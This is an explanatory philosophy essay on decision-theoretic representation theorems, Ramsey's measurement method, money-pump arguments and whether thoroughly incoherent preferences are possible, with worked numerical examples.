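# Can an agent's preferences be thoroughly incoherent? What decision theory shows and what it assumes

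## What does a representation theorem prove about an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with her beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. One branch is descriptive and concerns how people actually choose. The normative branch, which matters most here, concerns the conditions that a rational agent's attitudes would meet, whatever she believes or wants.

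The basic attitude is preference. An agent prefers x to y when she ranks x above y, where x and y may be bus rides, careers or whole states of the world. Theorists dispute whether such a ranking is a disposition to choose, a judgement about what is better or something else. Two other attitudes come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, usually measured from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent desires an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, mentions someone who would be wrong to stake her last dollar on an even chance of $2, because if she loses she cannot eat. The bet is fair in dollars, but losing her last dollar would lower her utility much more than winning another would raise it.

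The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. If a walk without an umbrella has utility 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and an agent's credence in rain is 0.25, the walk's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. In orthodox decision theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected utility.

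Hardly anyone could report her own utilities to one decimal place, so decision theorists need to explain where the numbers come from. The standard answer is to use representation theorems. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe these as clarifying the equivalences between statements about a relation, typically preference, and statements about numbers, typically utilities. The theorist starts with only a ranking of options, sets conditions on it, called axioms, and proves that any ranking that meets them is one that expected utilities would generate.

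Some philosophers, most notably Donald Davidson, hold the much stronger view that nothing could count as an agent with preferences unless it were largely coherent. Whether the theorems support that view at all depends on exactly what they prove.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The best-known axioms, published in 1944 by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concern preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield prizes with known chances. x ≽ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y, x ≻ y means that she strictly prefers x, and x ~ y means that she is indifferent between them. The lottery (q: x, 1−q: z) yields x with chance q and z otherwise. Her preferences satisfy the axioms when all of the following hold.

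- Completeness: for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. She can compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Her ranking never runs in a circle.
- Independence: for any z and any q above 0, x ≽ y exactly when (q: x, 1−q: z) ≽ (q: y, 1−q: z). What two lotteries have in common makes no difference to how she ranks them.
- Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, there is some chance q at which y ~ (q: x, 1−q: z). Nothing is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it.

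The continuity axiom implies that you would accept some chance of death in return for a small gain. This often strikes people as implausible, but they take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from worst to best and number them in order. These numbers show only the order, so averaging them is meaningless. Lotteries give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she is indifferent. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then setting the utilities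 u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this always works for an agent who satisfies the four axioms. There is then a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the sum of the utilities of L's prizes, each multiplied by its chance. The converse holds too, so that anyone whose preferences line up with expected utilities in this way satisfies all four axioms. The result does presuppose a great many lotteries. Whenever two lotteries are in the set that the agent ranks, every lottery with those two as prizes is in it as well, and she treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple one with the same final chances.

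The function u is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that one may choose its zero and unit freely, and those choices fix every other value. Setting u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5 instead puts Bangkok at 4, and the new scale is 4u + 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The theorem therefore gives meaning to the claim that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not to the claims that Bangkok is good in absolute terms or that one traveller wants Cardiff more than another does.

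### Where the credences come from

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, the agent is told the chances. People are seldom told the chances outside casinos, so a theorem about ordinary choice has to derive both the agent's credences and her utilities from her preferences. Such theorems differ in what they take as given, but Meacham and Weisberg (2011) state their general form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, then there is a credence function p, which obeys the laws of probability, and a utility function u, such that she prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher expected utility according to p and u.

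In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined the first representation theorem that didn't take probabilities as given. He started from preferences over hypothetical gambles of the form "x if E, otherwise y", and from what he called ethically neutral propositions, whose truth doesn't in itself matter to the agent. He left the proof unfinished, and few people read it for decades.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) separated states of the world, about which the agent has beliefs, from outcomes, which she wants or does not want. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Besides the requirement that the agent's preferences order all acts, his main axiom is the sure-thing principle, which is related to the independence axiom.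 Under this principle, if two acts lead to the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome does not affect which act the agent prefers. He defined comparative belief by betting, so an agent who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads more likely. An agent who satisfies all his axioms has exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

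The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker removed the separation in the 1960s. In their theory the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she will do, and each has both a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. The characteristic axiom, averaging, is that a disjunction of two incompatible propositions falls between them in the ranking. Bradley (2006) argues in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are not really rivals, since each results from restricting a more general theory to a particular kind of option.

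In Jeffrey's more economical theory, an agent's preferences need not determine a unique probability function. Suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather probability 0.5 each, with desirabilities −1 and 1, and nothing she ranks lies outside that range. Multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + Des/2, where Des is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same quantity. Dry weather now has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, and the new probabilities still obey the laws of probability. Her preferences therefore fit both an agent who thinks rain as likely as not and one who thinks it improbable. On a domain as rich as Bolker's, two different probability functions must also disagree about which of some propositions is likelier. This follows from a result by Villegas,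 cited by Steele and Stefánsson (2015) in *Notes to Decision Theory*, because any two probability functions on such a domain that agree on the whole order of likelihood are the same function. Some theorists count this lack of uniqueness as a defect. James Joyce, who proved a later theorem of this family, thinks it is appropriate, because reasonable conditions on preference ought not to settle every question about belief.

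Savage's p and u are the only pair that reproduces the agent's preferences when we multiply credence by utility and add the results. But Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that other pairs of functions, which are not probabilities and utilities, may reproduce the same preferences under a different rule. For instance, if we replace each event's probability with its square, then take the square root before weighting, the ranking of acts stays the same. The theorem therefore does not establish which pair, if any, corresponds to the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

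### Ramsey's method with numbers

The method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* first finds a neutral proposition that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false. It then uses that proposition to measure how strongly she prefers some things to others, and derives her credences from the strengths of her preferences. Working through the method with numbers makes it easier to follow and to see how much it assumes.

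Let E be the proposition that the serial number on a certain banknote is even, about which the agent cares nothing. She prefers $100 to $0. Offered "$100 if E, else $0" and the reverse, "$0 if E, else $100", she is indifferent. If she ranks gambles by expected utility, then

p(E)u($100) + [1 − p(E)]u($0) = p(E)u($0) + [1 − p(E)]u($100),

which simplifies to [2p(E) − 1][u($100) − u($0)] = 0. The second factor is not zero, since she prefers the $100. So p(E) = 0.5.

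The equation already contains the expected-utility rule and the assumption that her credences in E and not-E sum to 1. Ramsey's definition of probability presupposes the latter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. Someone with credence 0.4 in E and 0.4 in not-E would also be indifferent between the two gambles, and the method would assign her a credence of 0.5 in each.

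The next step is to build her utility scale, whose endpoints we can set arbitrarily at u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Suppose she is indifferent between $40 for certain and the gamble "$100 if E, else $0". Then u($40) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This step also depends on the assumption that she follows the rule. Another agent might assign $40 a utility of 0.4, but give the worse outcome of such a gamble a weight of 0.6 when her credence in it is only 0.5. She values the gamble at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so she is also indifferent between it and $40, and the method again yields u($40) = 0.5. That figure is wrong for her, and the error will carry over into every later figure.

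The same method divides the lower half of the scale. If the original agent values $15 and "$40 if E, else $0" equally, then u($15) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. We can now measure her credence in something she does care about, such as rain. Suppose she also values $15 and "$100 if rain, else $0" equally. The gamble's expected utility is p(rain) × 1 + [1 − p(rain)] × 0 = p(rain), so p(rain) = 0.25.

This last step assumes that $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems all assume utilities of this kind, and so misdescribe anyone whose utilities vary with the state of the world. The step also assumes transitivity. The gambles "$40 if E, else $0" and "$100 if rain, else $0" are each worth $15 to her, so she should be indifferent between them, but no one has asked her to compare them. If she prefers one, the derivation fails.

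A similar check works for her credences. By the rule, "$100 if E, else $40" has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Suppose she values it at $65, so that $65 also has utility 0.75. Then "$100 if dry, else $0" should be worth $65 to her, because her credence in dry weather should be 0.75. If she would sell it for $50, which has a utility between 0.5 and 0.75, her measured credences in rain and in dry weather add up to less than 1, and no choice of p and u will fit all her answers.

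None of this counts against Ramsey, who knew what he was assuming. As Buchak reads him, he assumed that people's preferences conform to the axioms and used the equivalence to find out what they believe and desire. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes the axioms as an attempt to characterise the preferences to which the measurement applies. Three years later Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, replaced his psychological reading of subjective probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On either reading, the method assumes coherence from the start. It can show that a given agent is coherent only by failing to find a contradiction as questioning continues.

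### Coherent preferences and plentiful ones

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* draws the same lesson from all four theorems, that numbers can represent agents whose preferences have a "sufficiently rich and coherent structure". An agent's preferences may have richness or coherence without the other.

Some axioms are necessary for the representation, in the sense that every ranking by expected utility satisfies them. Transitivity is the clearest case. An agent who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would need expected utilities with EU(x) > EU(y) > EU(z) > EU(x), and no numbers are like that. Independence is necessary for a reason one can also read off the arithmetic. The expected utilities of (q: x, 1−q: z) and (q: y, 1−q: z) differ by q[u(x) − u(y)]. The contribution of z has cancelled out, and what remains has the same sign as u(x) − u(y). (Rival theories that give up independence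 replace this arithmetic with something else.)

Other axioms are structural, meaning they ensure that there are enough options, or enough variety in the agent's attitudes towards them, for the proof to work. Bradley (the 2015 book) reports that the philosopher Patrick Suppes put two of Savage's axioms in this class. One is that the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The other, non-atomicity, implies that the states of the world can be divided into events of arbitrarily low probability, as they could if someone could always toss a coin once more. Joyce adds completeness and the assumption, which Savage built into his framework but did not number, that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

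That assumption requires some very odd acts. Suppose, to adapt a case of Bradley's, that receiving £100 is worth less to someone when inflation is high. Savage's theory then works only if she describes the outcome more finely, as "£100 when inflation is low". But the theory also requires an act that yields "£100 when inflation is low" in states where inflation is high, and she must have a view about how good that act would be. The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage, who replied that such acts serve something like construction lines in geometry. *Some open problems in the foundations of subjective probability* argues that nobody can carry out some of the acts the proof needs, which is a severe weakness in a theory that claims to be about behaviour.

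An agent with no opinion about impossible acts is not thereby incoherent, and she may still be perfectly representable. Suppose a woman has considered only two options, a walk with an umbrella and a walk without one, and two states, rain and no rain. She prefers to take the umbrella. She has no ranking of impossible acts and no finely divided events, so she falls far short of Savage's structural conditions. We can still represent her by assigning utility 1 to a dry walk without the umbrella, 0.8 to a walk with it in any weather, and 0 to a soaking. If her credence in rain is r, the walk without the umbrella has expected utility 1 − r, which is below 0.8 for any r above 0.2. Credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 therefore all fit her preference. If she has a problem, it is that too many representations fit her. An agent who is indifferent between everything is an extreme case, since a constant utility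 function represents her with any credences.

If the woman had a third option, staying at home, her preferences could form a cycle. She might prefer taking the umbrella to going without it, going without it to staying at home, and staying at home to taking the umbrella. No credences and utilities fit these preferences. Adding more states, coin tosses or imaginary acts might have made her earlier preferences satisfy every axiom, but it can't help here because these three preferences already conflict.

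Completeness doesn't fit neatly into either class. The standard representation needs it, because any two numbers can be compared, so a ranking that matches one set of expected utilities must be complete. But someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and it is hard to see why rationality would require her to have one. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists settle for the weaker condition that it should be possible to fill the gaps in her preferences without violating any requirement of rationality. Each way of filling them that satisfies all the axioms then has its own p and u, and all of these agree with every preference she actually has. Cyclic preferences fail this condition, because filling gaps leaves the cycle in place.

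Savage's proof still needs structural axioms such as non-atomicity. Without non-atomicity, his axioms yield an ordering of events by likelihood that closely resembles a probability ordering, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this does not ensure that a probability function fits it. Some agents who satisfy every axiom except non-atomicity will have a representation and others may not, so each case has to be checked. We therefore learn little from the fact that someone violates one of Savage's axioms unless we know which one.

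If an agent's preferences violate transitivity, no expected-utility representation of them exists, but it doesn't follow that there could be no such agent. The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have a representation, and the arithmetic above shows that preferences with a representation are transitive. Neither result rules out a person who prefers the umbrella to no umbrella, no umbrella to staying at home, and staying at home to the umbrella. Ruling her out would require the further premise that anyone who has preferences at all has preferences that some p and u can represent, or nearly so, and that premise is not part of the mathematics.

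## What would have to be shown for incoherent preferences to be impossible?

The woman whose preferences about her umbrella form a cycle is not a counterexample to any representation theorem. The theorems support the conditional claim that if an agent's preferences satisfy a theory's axioms, then she is rational by that theory, and the theory can represent her as having credences and utilities. People who think that incoherent agents could not exist need the impossibility claim that no possible agent has preferences far from the axioms of every defensible decision theory. A theory is defensible, in this sense, if one can reasonably hold that its axioms are requirements of rationality.

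The conditional claim doesn't entail the impossibility claim, just as Pythagoras's theorem doesn't entail that every triangle has a right angle. A statement of the form "if A then B" is true of anything that isn't A. The conditional claim is therefore true of the woman with the umbrella, and it would still be true if everyone alive were like her. The theorems are necessary truths, so the whole conditional holds for every possible agent, but it doesn't follow that every possible agent satisfies the "if" clause.

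### One theory for everyone, or a theory for each

The claim that thoroughly incoherent preferences are impossible has two readings. On the single-theory reading, there is one defensible theory whose axioms every possible agent nearly satisfies. On the agent-by-agent reading, every possible agent nearly satisfies the axioms of some defensible theory, but different agents may need different theories. The single-theory reading is stronger, because it implies the agent-by-agent reading but isn't implied by it.

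Two examples show how the readings can differ. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Giving each option in the first pair a one-in-three chance of being replaced by nothing produces the second pair, so these preferences violate independence. With the utility of $0 set to 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half.

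A theory without the independence axiom can fit his preferences. Suppose it multiplies utilities by weights instead of chances, and that for him the chances 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 have weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. If $3 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility 0.5, then a sure $1 million beats an even chance of $3 million by 0.5 to 0.4, and a one-in-three chance of $3 million beats a two-in-three chance of $1 million by 0.3 to 0.25.

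The other example comes from EJT's *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. It doesn't, so she has a gap in her preferences, which violates completeness.

Suppose most of these two people's preferences are like this, and the only defensible theories are one that drops independence and one that drops completeness. Each person then satisfies a defensible theory, but no defensible theory covers both of them. A weaker theory that drops both axioms would cover everyone discussed so far, but anyone proposing it would have to argue that what remains is still a theory of rationality. The more axioms a theory drops, the less interesting it is that every agent nearly satisfies the rest.

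The man who wants his sure million is therefore a problem for the view that all agents nearly maximise expected utility, but not for the agent-by-agent reading. Refuting that reading requires a possible agent who is far from every theory on the list. The impossibility claim, as worded above, is the agent-by-agent one. This is the better version to test, because anything that refutes it also refutes the single-theory reading.

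### Conceptual, psychological and practical impossibility

Incoherent preferences are conceptually impossible if nothing could count as having them, just as nothing could count as a married bachelor. They are psychologically impossible if no human mind, or no mind of some other given kind, can have them. They are practically impossible if an agent who had them couldn't keep functioning, like a castaway who will drink only seawater. Practical impossibility doesn't imply that there are no such agents, since the castaway exists until he dies. Psychological impossibility doesn't imply conceptual impossibility either, just as hearing a 50-kilohertz tone is impossible for humans but not for bats.

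The claim that thoroughly incoherent preferences are impossible is conceptual, because it concerns every possible agent. One well-attested person with such preferences would refute it, but a long search that found no one would show at most that human psychology doesn't produce them.

Some incoherent preferences are conceptually impossible. Gustafsson defines preferring x to y as liking x at least as much as y while not liking y at least as much as x. Someone who preferred x to y and also y to x would then both like y at least as much as x and not do so, which is a contradiction. The definition alone rules this out, without any claim about psychology. But it doesn't rule out the three preferences of the woman with the umbrella, because they concern three different pairs and so don't contradict one another.

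A longer cycle may be conceptually possible for some attitudes but not others. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz reports that Howard Sobel distinguishes two attitudes. One is how welcome an option would be to the agent, given what she now believes. The other is how she ranks two options on the supposition that one or the other will come about. Degrees of welcomeness fall on a single scale, so they can't form a cycle, but the pairwise rankings can, because each pair involves a different supposition, which may change what she expects from the options.

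### What a proof would need

Anyone who wants to prove the impossibility claim needs a list of the defensible theories. The man with the sure million is a potential counterexample if the list contains only expected utility theory, but not if it also includes a theory without independence. Nobody can be far from a theory with no axioms, so including one would make the claim trivially true. The theories on the list may not all require transitivity. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, rejects the idea of one true theory of rationality and thinks that the role of transitivity should depend on the purposes of the model. If some defensible theory permits cycles, the woman with the umbrella may not be a counterexample.

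The word "far" also needs a measure. Suppose that she ranks ninety-seven more things without falling into another cycle. Her only trio of options used to be cyclic, and now one trio in 161,700 is. If we measure distance by the share of cyclic trios, she has gone from as incoherent as possible to nearly coherent. But someone could still extract just as much from her by trading around her one cycle, and by that measure she is as far from coherence as before. Without an agreed measure, a defender of the claim could count any awkward case as near, and an opponent could count it as far.

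A proof that incoherent preferences are impossible would also depend on how the options are described. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, consider someone who prefers x to y and y to z, and at a later time prefers z to x. They treat x at the earlier time and x at the later time as different alternatives, so there is no cycle. This is sensible when a person's valuation has changed, but applied without limit it would eliminate every cycle that anyone could exhibit, because people make their choices one after another. The proof would then succeed only because it counted no pattern of choices as incoherent, not even that of someone who decided everything by tossing a coin.

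The last and hardest step is to give a reason why having preferences requires being close to the axioms. A list, a measure and a rule for describing options would let us sort people into those near the axioms and those far from them, but they would give us no ground for saying that nobody could be far. Davidson later offered a reason based on what it takes to interpret someone as having beliefs and desires at all. Reserving the word "preference" for coherent rankings would not supply such a reason. The woman would still choose the umbrella over going without and her sofa over the umbrella, and we would need another word for the states that lead her to do so.

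### From measurement to existence

Ramsey's method for measuring credences and utilities might seem to supply this reason, because it breaks down when an agent violates the axioms. One might infer that we can measure an agent's attitudes only if she satisfies the axioms, and therefore that she has attitudes only if she satisfies them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a method can fail to measure something that exists. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure the air temperature in an Antarctic winter, but an alcohol thermometer can. To infer from a failed measurement that an agent has no attitude, we need the further premise that having an attitude is nothing more than yielding a result under this method.

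Some decision theorists accept something like that premise for credences and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes as orthodox the view that credences and utilities are mathematical constructs out of preferences. On this view, an agent's preferences match her expected utilities by conceptual necessity, so if the expected utilities we calculated don't match her preferences, the numbers we used weren't her credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems cannot characterise credences and utilities in this way.

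But if the orthodox view is right, the woman with the umbrella has no credences or utilities of the kind that expected utility theory describes. She may still have preferences, because on that view credences and utilities are constructed from preferences. We found that she violates transitivity by looking at her preferences among her three options, so we can't use the violation to show that she has no such preferences.

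### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is about money. In the 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, a cynical head of department offers a Mr. S. his choice of three jobs:

- a: full professor at $5,000
- b: associate professor at $5,500
- c: assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers job a to job b and b to c, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers c to a, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. Davidson and colleagues first object that he can't choose rationally, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Rabinowicz thinks this conclusion is too hasty. If a preference between two jobs is a judgement about which to choose when only those two are available, it needn't determine which is worth choosing when all three are available. All three might then be equally worth choosing.

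The head of department lets Mr. S. have b instead of c for $25, and then a instead of b for another $25. He then calls Mr. S. back to point out that Mr. S. would rather have c. The 1955 paper credits the story to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation and ends it there. A third payment of $25 would put Mr. S. back at c with $75 less, and eighty rounds would cost him $6,000, an assistant professor's entire salary. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to 1965 and doubts that the 1955 story was meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept. The point may have been only that he would regret any choice.

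The pump works only if Mr. S. values each swap at more than $25, even after paying for the earlier ones. His preferences mustn't change along the way, and someone must be able to offer him the jobs in this order. He must also consider each offer as if it were the last. Even then, it follows only that he loses money. To conclude that his preferences are irrational, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that rational preferences never force anyone to be irrational in any possible situation. He defends the second assumption by arguing that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to meet.

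The word "knowingly" matters because Mr. S. can avoid being pumped for money if he knows what offers are coming. As Rabinowicz reports, Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that someone with this foresight can refuse to trade and "need not act as if he wore blinders." Suppose that Mr. S. holds a and knows that the head will offer him c for a, then b for c, then a for b, for $25 each. Working backwards, he sees that if he held b, he would pay to get a, so accepting b would leave him with a and $75 less. He would rather stop at c, having paid $25. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying $25 for a job he prefers to his old one.

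For some years Rabinowicz agreed that foresight stops the pump. In 1997 he found a version that foresight doesn't stop, in which the exploiter keeps making offers after a refusal. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a neater version, in which the exploiter asks for money first. Mr. S. again holds a. He knows that he will get up to three offers and that accepting any of them ends the bargaining. The table starts with the last offer because his reasoning starts there.

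| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap a for c | c | a | Accepts, since he prefers c to a |
| Second: swap a for b | b | c, because he would accept the third offer | Accepts, since he prefers b to c |
| First: pay $25 and keep a | a, less $25 | b, because he would accept the second offer | Accepts, if a less $25 is still better than b |

Mr. S. pays $25 for a job that he already had and could have kept for nothing by refusing three times. He pays because he has foresight. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the victim pays more than $1 million.

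Mr. S. might resolve to refuse every offer and then do so, a kind of resoluteness that Ned McClennen has defended. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer arrived, Mr. S. would be turning down a job that he prefers, all things considered. If making the plan changes his preferences, so that he now ranks a above c, he avoids the loss by giving up his cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. Mr. S. might answer that he cares about keeping to his plans. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about that for its own sake, and acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which puts no such limits on what people may want. Someone who rejects this limit can have cyclic preferences and still avoid losing money.

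Others accept that Mr. S. is exploitable but deny that this shows his preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz holds that if cyclic preferences are irrational, something other than the money pump has to show it. According to Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Isaac Levi went further and thought that arguments from a series of choices over time have no validity at all.

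### Why the pump needs a possible victim

Even if all these objections fail, the money-pump argument shows only that Mr. S. is irrational or that he stands to lose money, and both conclusions presuppose that there could be a Mr. S. To show that his preferences are impossible, the argument would have to derive a contradiction from the supposition that he has them, as the proof that there is no largest prime number derives one from the supposition that there is. It derives only that Mr. S. loses $75, which is consistent with his having cyclic preferences.

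Gustafsson lists the possibility of the money pump among his assumptions. He needs this assumption because his principle that rational preferences never force anyone into irrationality covers only possible situations, so a pump whose victim could not exist would not support his argument. He needs no pump for cycles of two steps, because his definition of preference already excludes them.

None of this proves that Mr. S. is possible, since an argument can presuppose something false. Davidson and colleagues recognized one possible objection, which is that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each might come from a momentary ranking that is rational. They found it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, with particular choices as evidence for it. On that view, his choices are evidence of an irrational ranking, though we should reconsider if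 we learned that he had changed his mind about a and c between choices.

We can also explain how a sane person could come to have such a ranking. Rabinowicz borrows an example about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. A shopper can't tell close shades apart, but can tell shades that are further apart. Between boxes x and y, she sees a difference only in the blue balls and prefers y's. Between y and z, she sees a difference only in the green balls and prefers z's. Between z and x, she sees a difference only in the red balls and prefers x's. Each time, she reasonably picks the box that looks better in one colour and the same in the others, so she prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, which is a cycle.

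### Would exploitation or selection remove such agents?

The fact that cyclic agents can be exploited doesn't show that they are rare, because a money pump needs an operator. To be exploited, Mr. S. would have to meet someone who knows all three of his preferences, controls all three jobs and is willing to keep taking his money. The shopper's cycle costs her nothing if nobody asks her to trade boxes. Christensen (1996) reports a similar objection to arguments that incoherent degrees of belief lead to sure betting losses. The objection is that no clever bookies know my degrees of belief and can force me to bet.

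Suppose, though, that cyclic preferences are inherited and reduce reproduction. If half the people in a large population have them and leave 10% fewer descendants in each generation than everyone else, their share will fall to about half of one per cent after fifty generations. In a small population, such preferences might well die out. But that wouldn't show that they are impossible, because selection can remove only agents that have existed. It also isn't clear that selection always works against cycles. According to Veit, research in biology and the cognitive sciences has shown that creatures violate transitivity and can do so rationally.

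Selection against losing money also need not produce preferences that satisfy the axioms. EJT makes this point in reply to writers on AI safety who infer that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility because they won't choose options that are worse by their own lights. The woman with the egg and the album might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar, since she prefers neither side of either trade. She can avoid the loss by refusing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album. This rule never requires her to choose against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Her preferences are as incomplete as before, but nobody can use them to pump her for money.

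## What attitudes does an agent have when she satisfies the axioms, and when she does not?

On the orthodox view, credences and utilities are just the numbers that a representation theorem yields, so someone with cyclic preferences has none. We can test that view first on someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, by asking whether the numbers the theorems yield for her describe her mind.

### The same preferences from different beliefs

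Ramsey's method gave the woman in the first section a credence of 0.25 in rain, because she valued the gamble "$100 if rain, else $0" at $15, which has utility 0.25 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described rival beliefs that would lead to the same preferences. Where Ramsey's method gives her a credence p, she instead has a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so she believes contradictions to degree 1 and tautologies to degree 10. Her b for rain is 9 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.25, and her b for dry weather is 9 × 0.75 + 1 = 7.75. These add up to 11, but her b for "rain or dry weather" is 10. The probabilities of two incompatible propositions must add up to the probability that one or the other is true, so b is not a probability function, even after we divide it by 10.

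If we multiplied b by utility in the usual way, the gamble would be worth 3.25 × 1 + 7.75 × 0 = 3.25 and a sure $15 would be worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. She would then prefer the gamble, but she is indifferent. So we also change the rule, and subtract 1 from b before multiplying. The gamble is now worth (3.25 − 1) × 1 + (7.75 − 1) × 0 = 2.25, and $15 is worth (10 − 1) × 0.25 = 2.25, which matches her indifference. The new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it ranks every pair of options as expected utility does.

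As with Bradley's squared probabilities, the theorem's uniqueness result applies only once we have chosen the rule and required the beliefs to be probabilities.

It is hard to deny that b is just p on a scale from 1 to 10, like Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, because equal steps in p are still equal steps in b. But Meacham and Weisberg use a function that does not preserve equal steps, f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2 for any p below 1. It assigns −2/3 to rain, 0 to an even chance and 2 to dry weather. Raising a credence from 0.25 to 0.5 is then a step of 2/3, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 is a step of 2. If p and f describe the same state of mind, there is no fact about which change of confidence is larger.

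Zynda accepts this and holds that the only real features of someone's beliefs are those that all the functions fitting her preferences share. On this view, she can think dry weather likelier than rain, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it much likelier. Zynda also cannot say that one person is more confident of something than another person is. Meacham and Weisberg think that this gives up too much. You would hardly pause before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might pause over whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap in your confidence helps to explain the difference. How long someone takes to decide is evidence about her beliefs that her ranking of options leaves out, so her beliefs seem to include more than any theorem could extract from the ranking.

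### Holmes with Moriarty's attitudes

The functions b and f at least put propositions in the same order as p. Meacham and Weisberg also describe someone whose preferences no longer reflect his beliefs and desires at all. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is now very confident that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in peril, and he badly wants that, yet he still prefers, and takes, a course that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so we get the same p and u from them as before, but these no longer describe his credences and utilities.

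A law of psychology or a conceptual truth might tie preferences to beliefs and desires in a way that rules this out, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that any such tie would be a further assumption, which the theorem doesn't supply. They are right, though it's less clear that Holmes's case is possible. If he feels sick with disappointment whenever Adler gets home safely, we have some reason to think he has Moriarty's desires. But if nothing he does, says or feels has changed, it's hard to see what having those desires would amount to.

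Suppose Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the glass of malt whisky in front of him, but prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences satisfy all the axioms, since they match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility. So satisfying a theory's axioms guarantees that an agent is rational by that theory only if the theory's only requirements are on preferences. If it also requires Jones to do what his own beliefs and desires recommend, he is irrational even though he satisfies the axioms.

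### Credences for people who violate the axioms

Most people violate the axioms at least sometimes, and when they do, no p and u reproduce all their preferences. Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways one might still use the theorems to explain what credences and utilities are.

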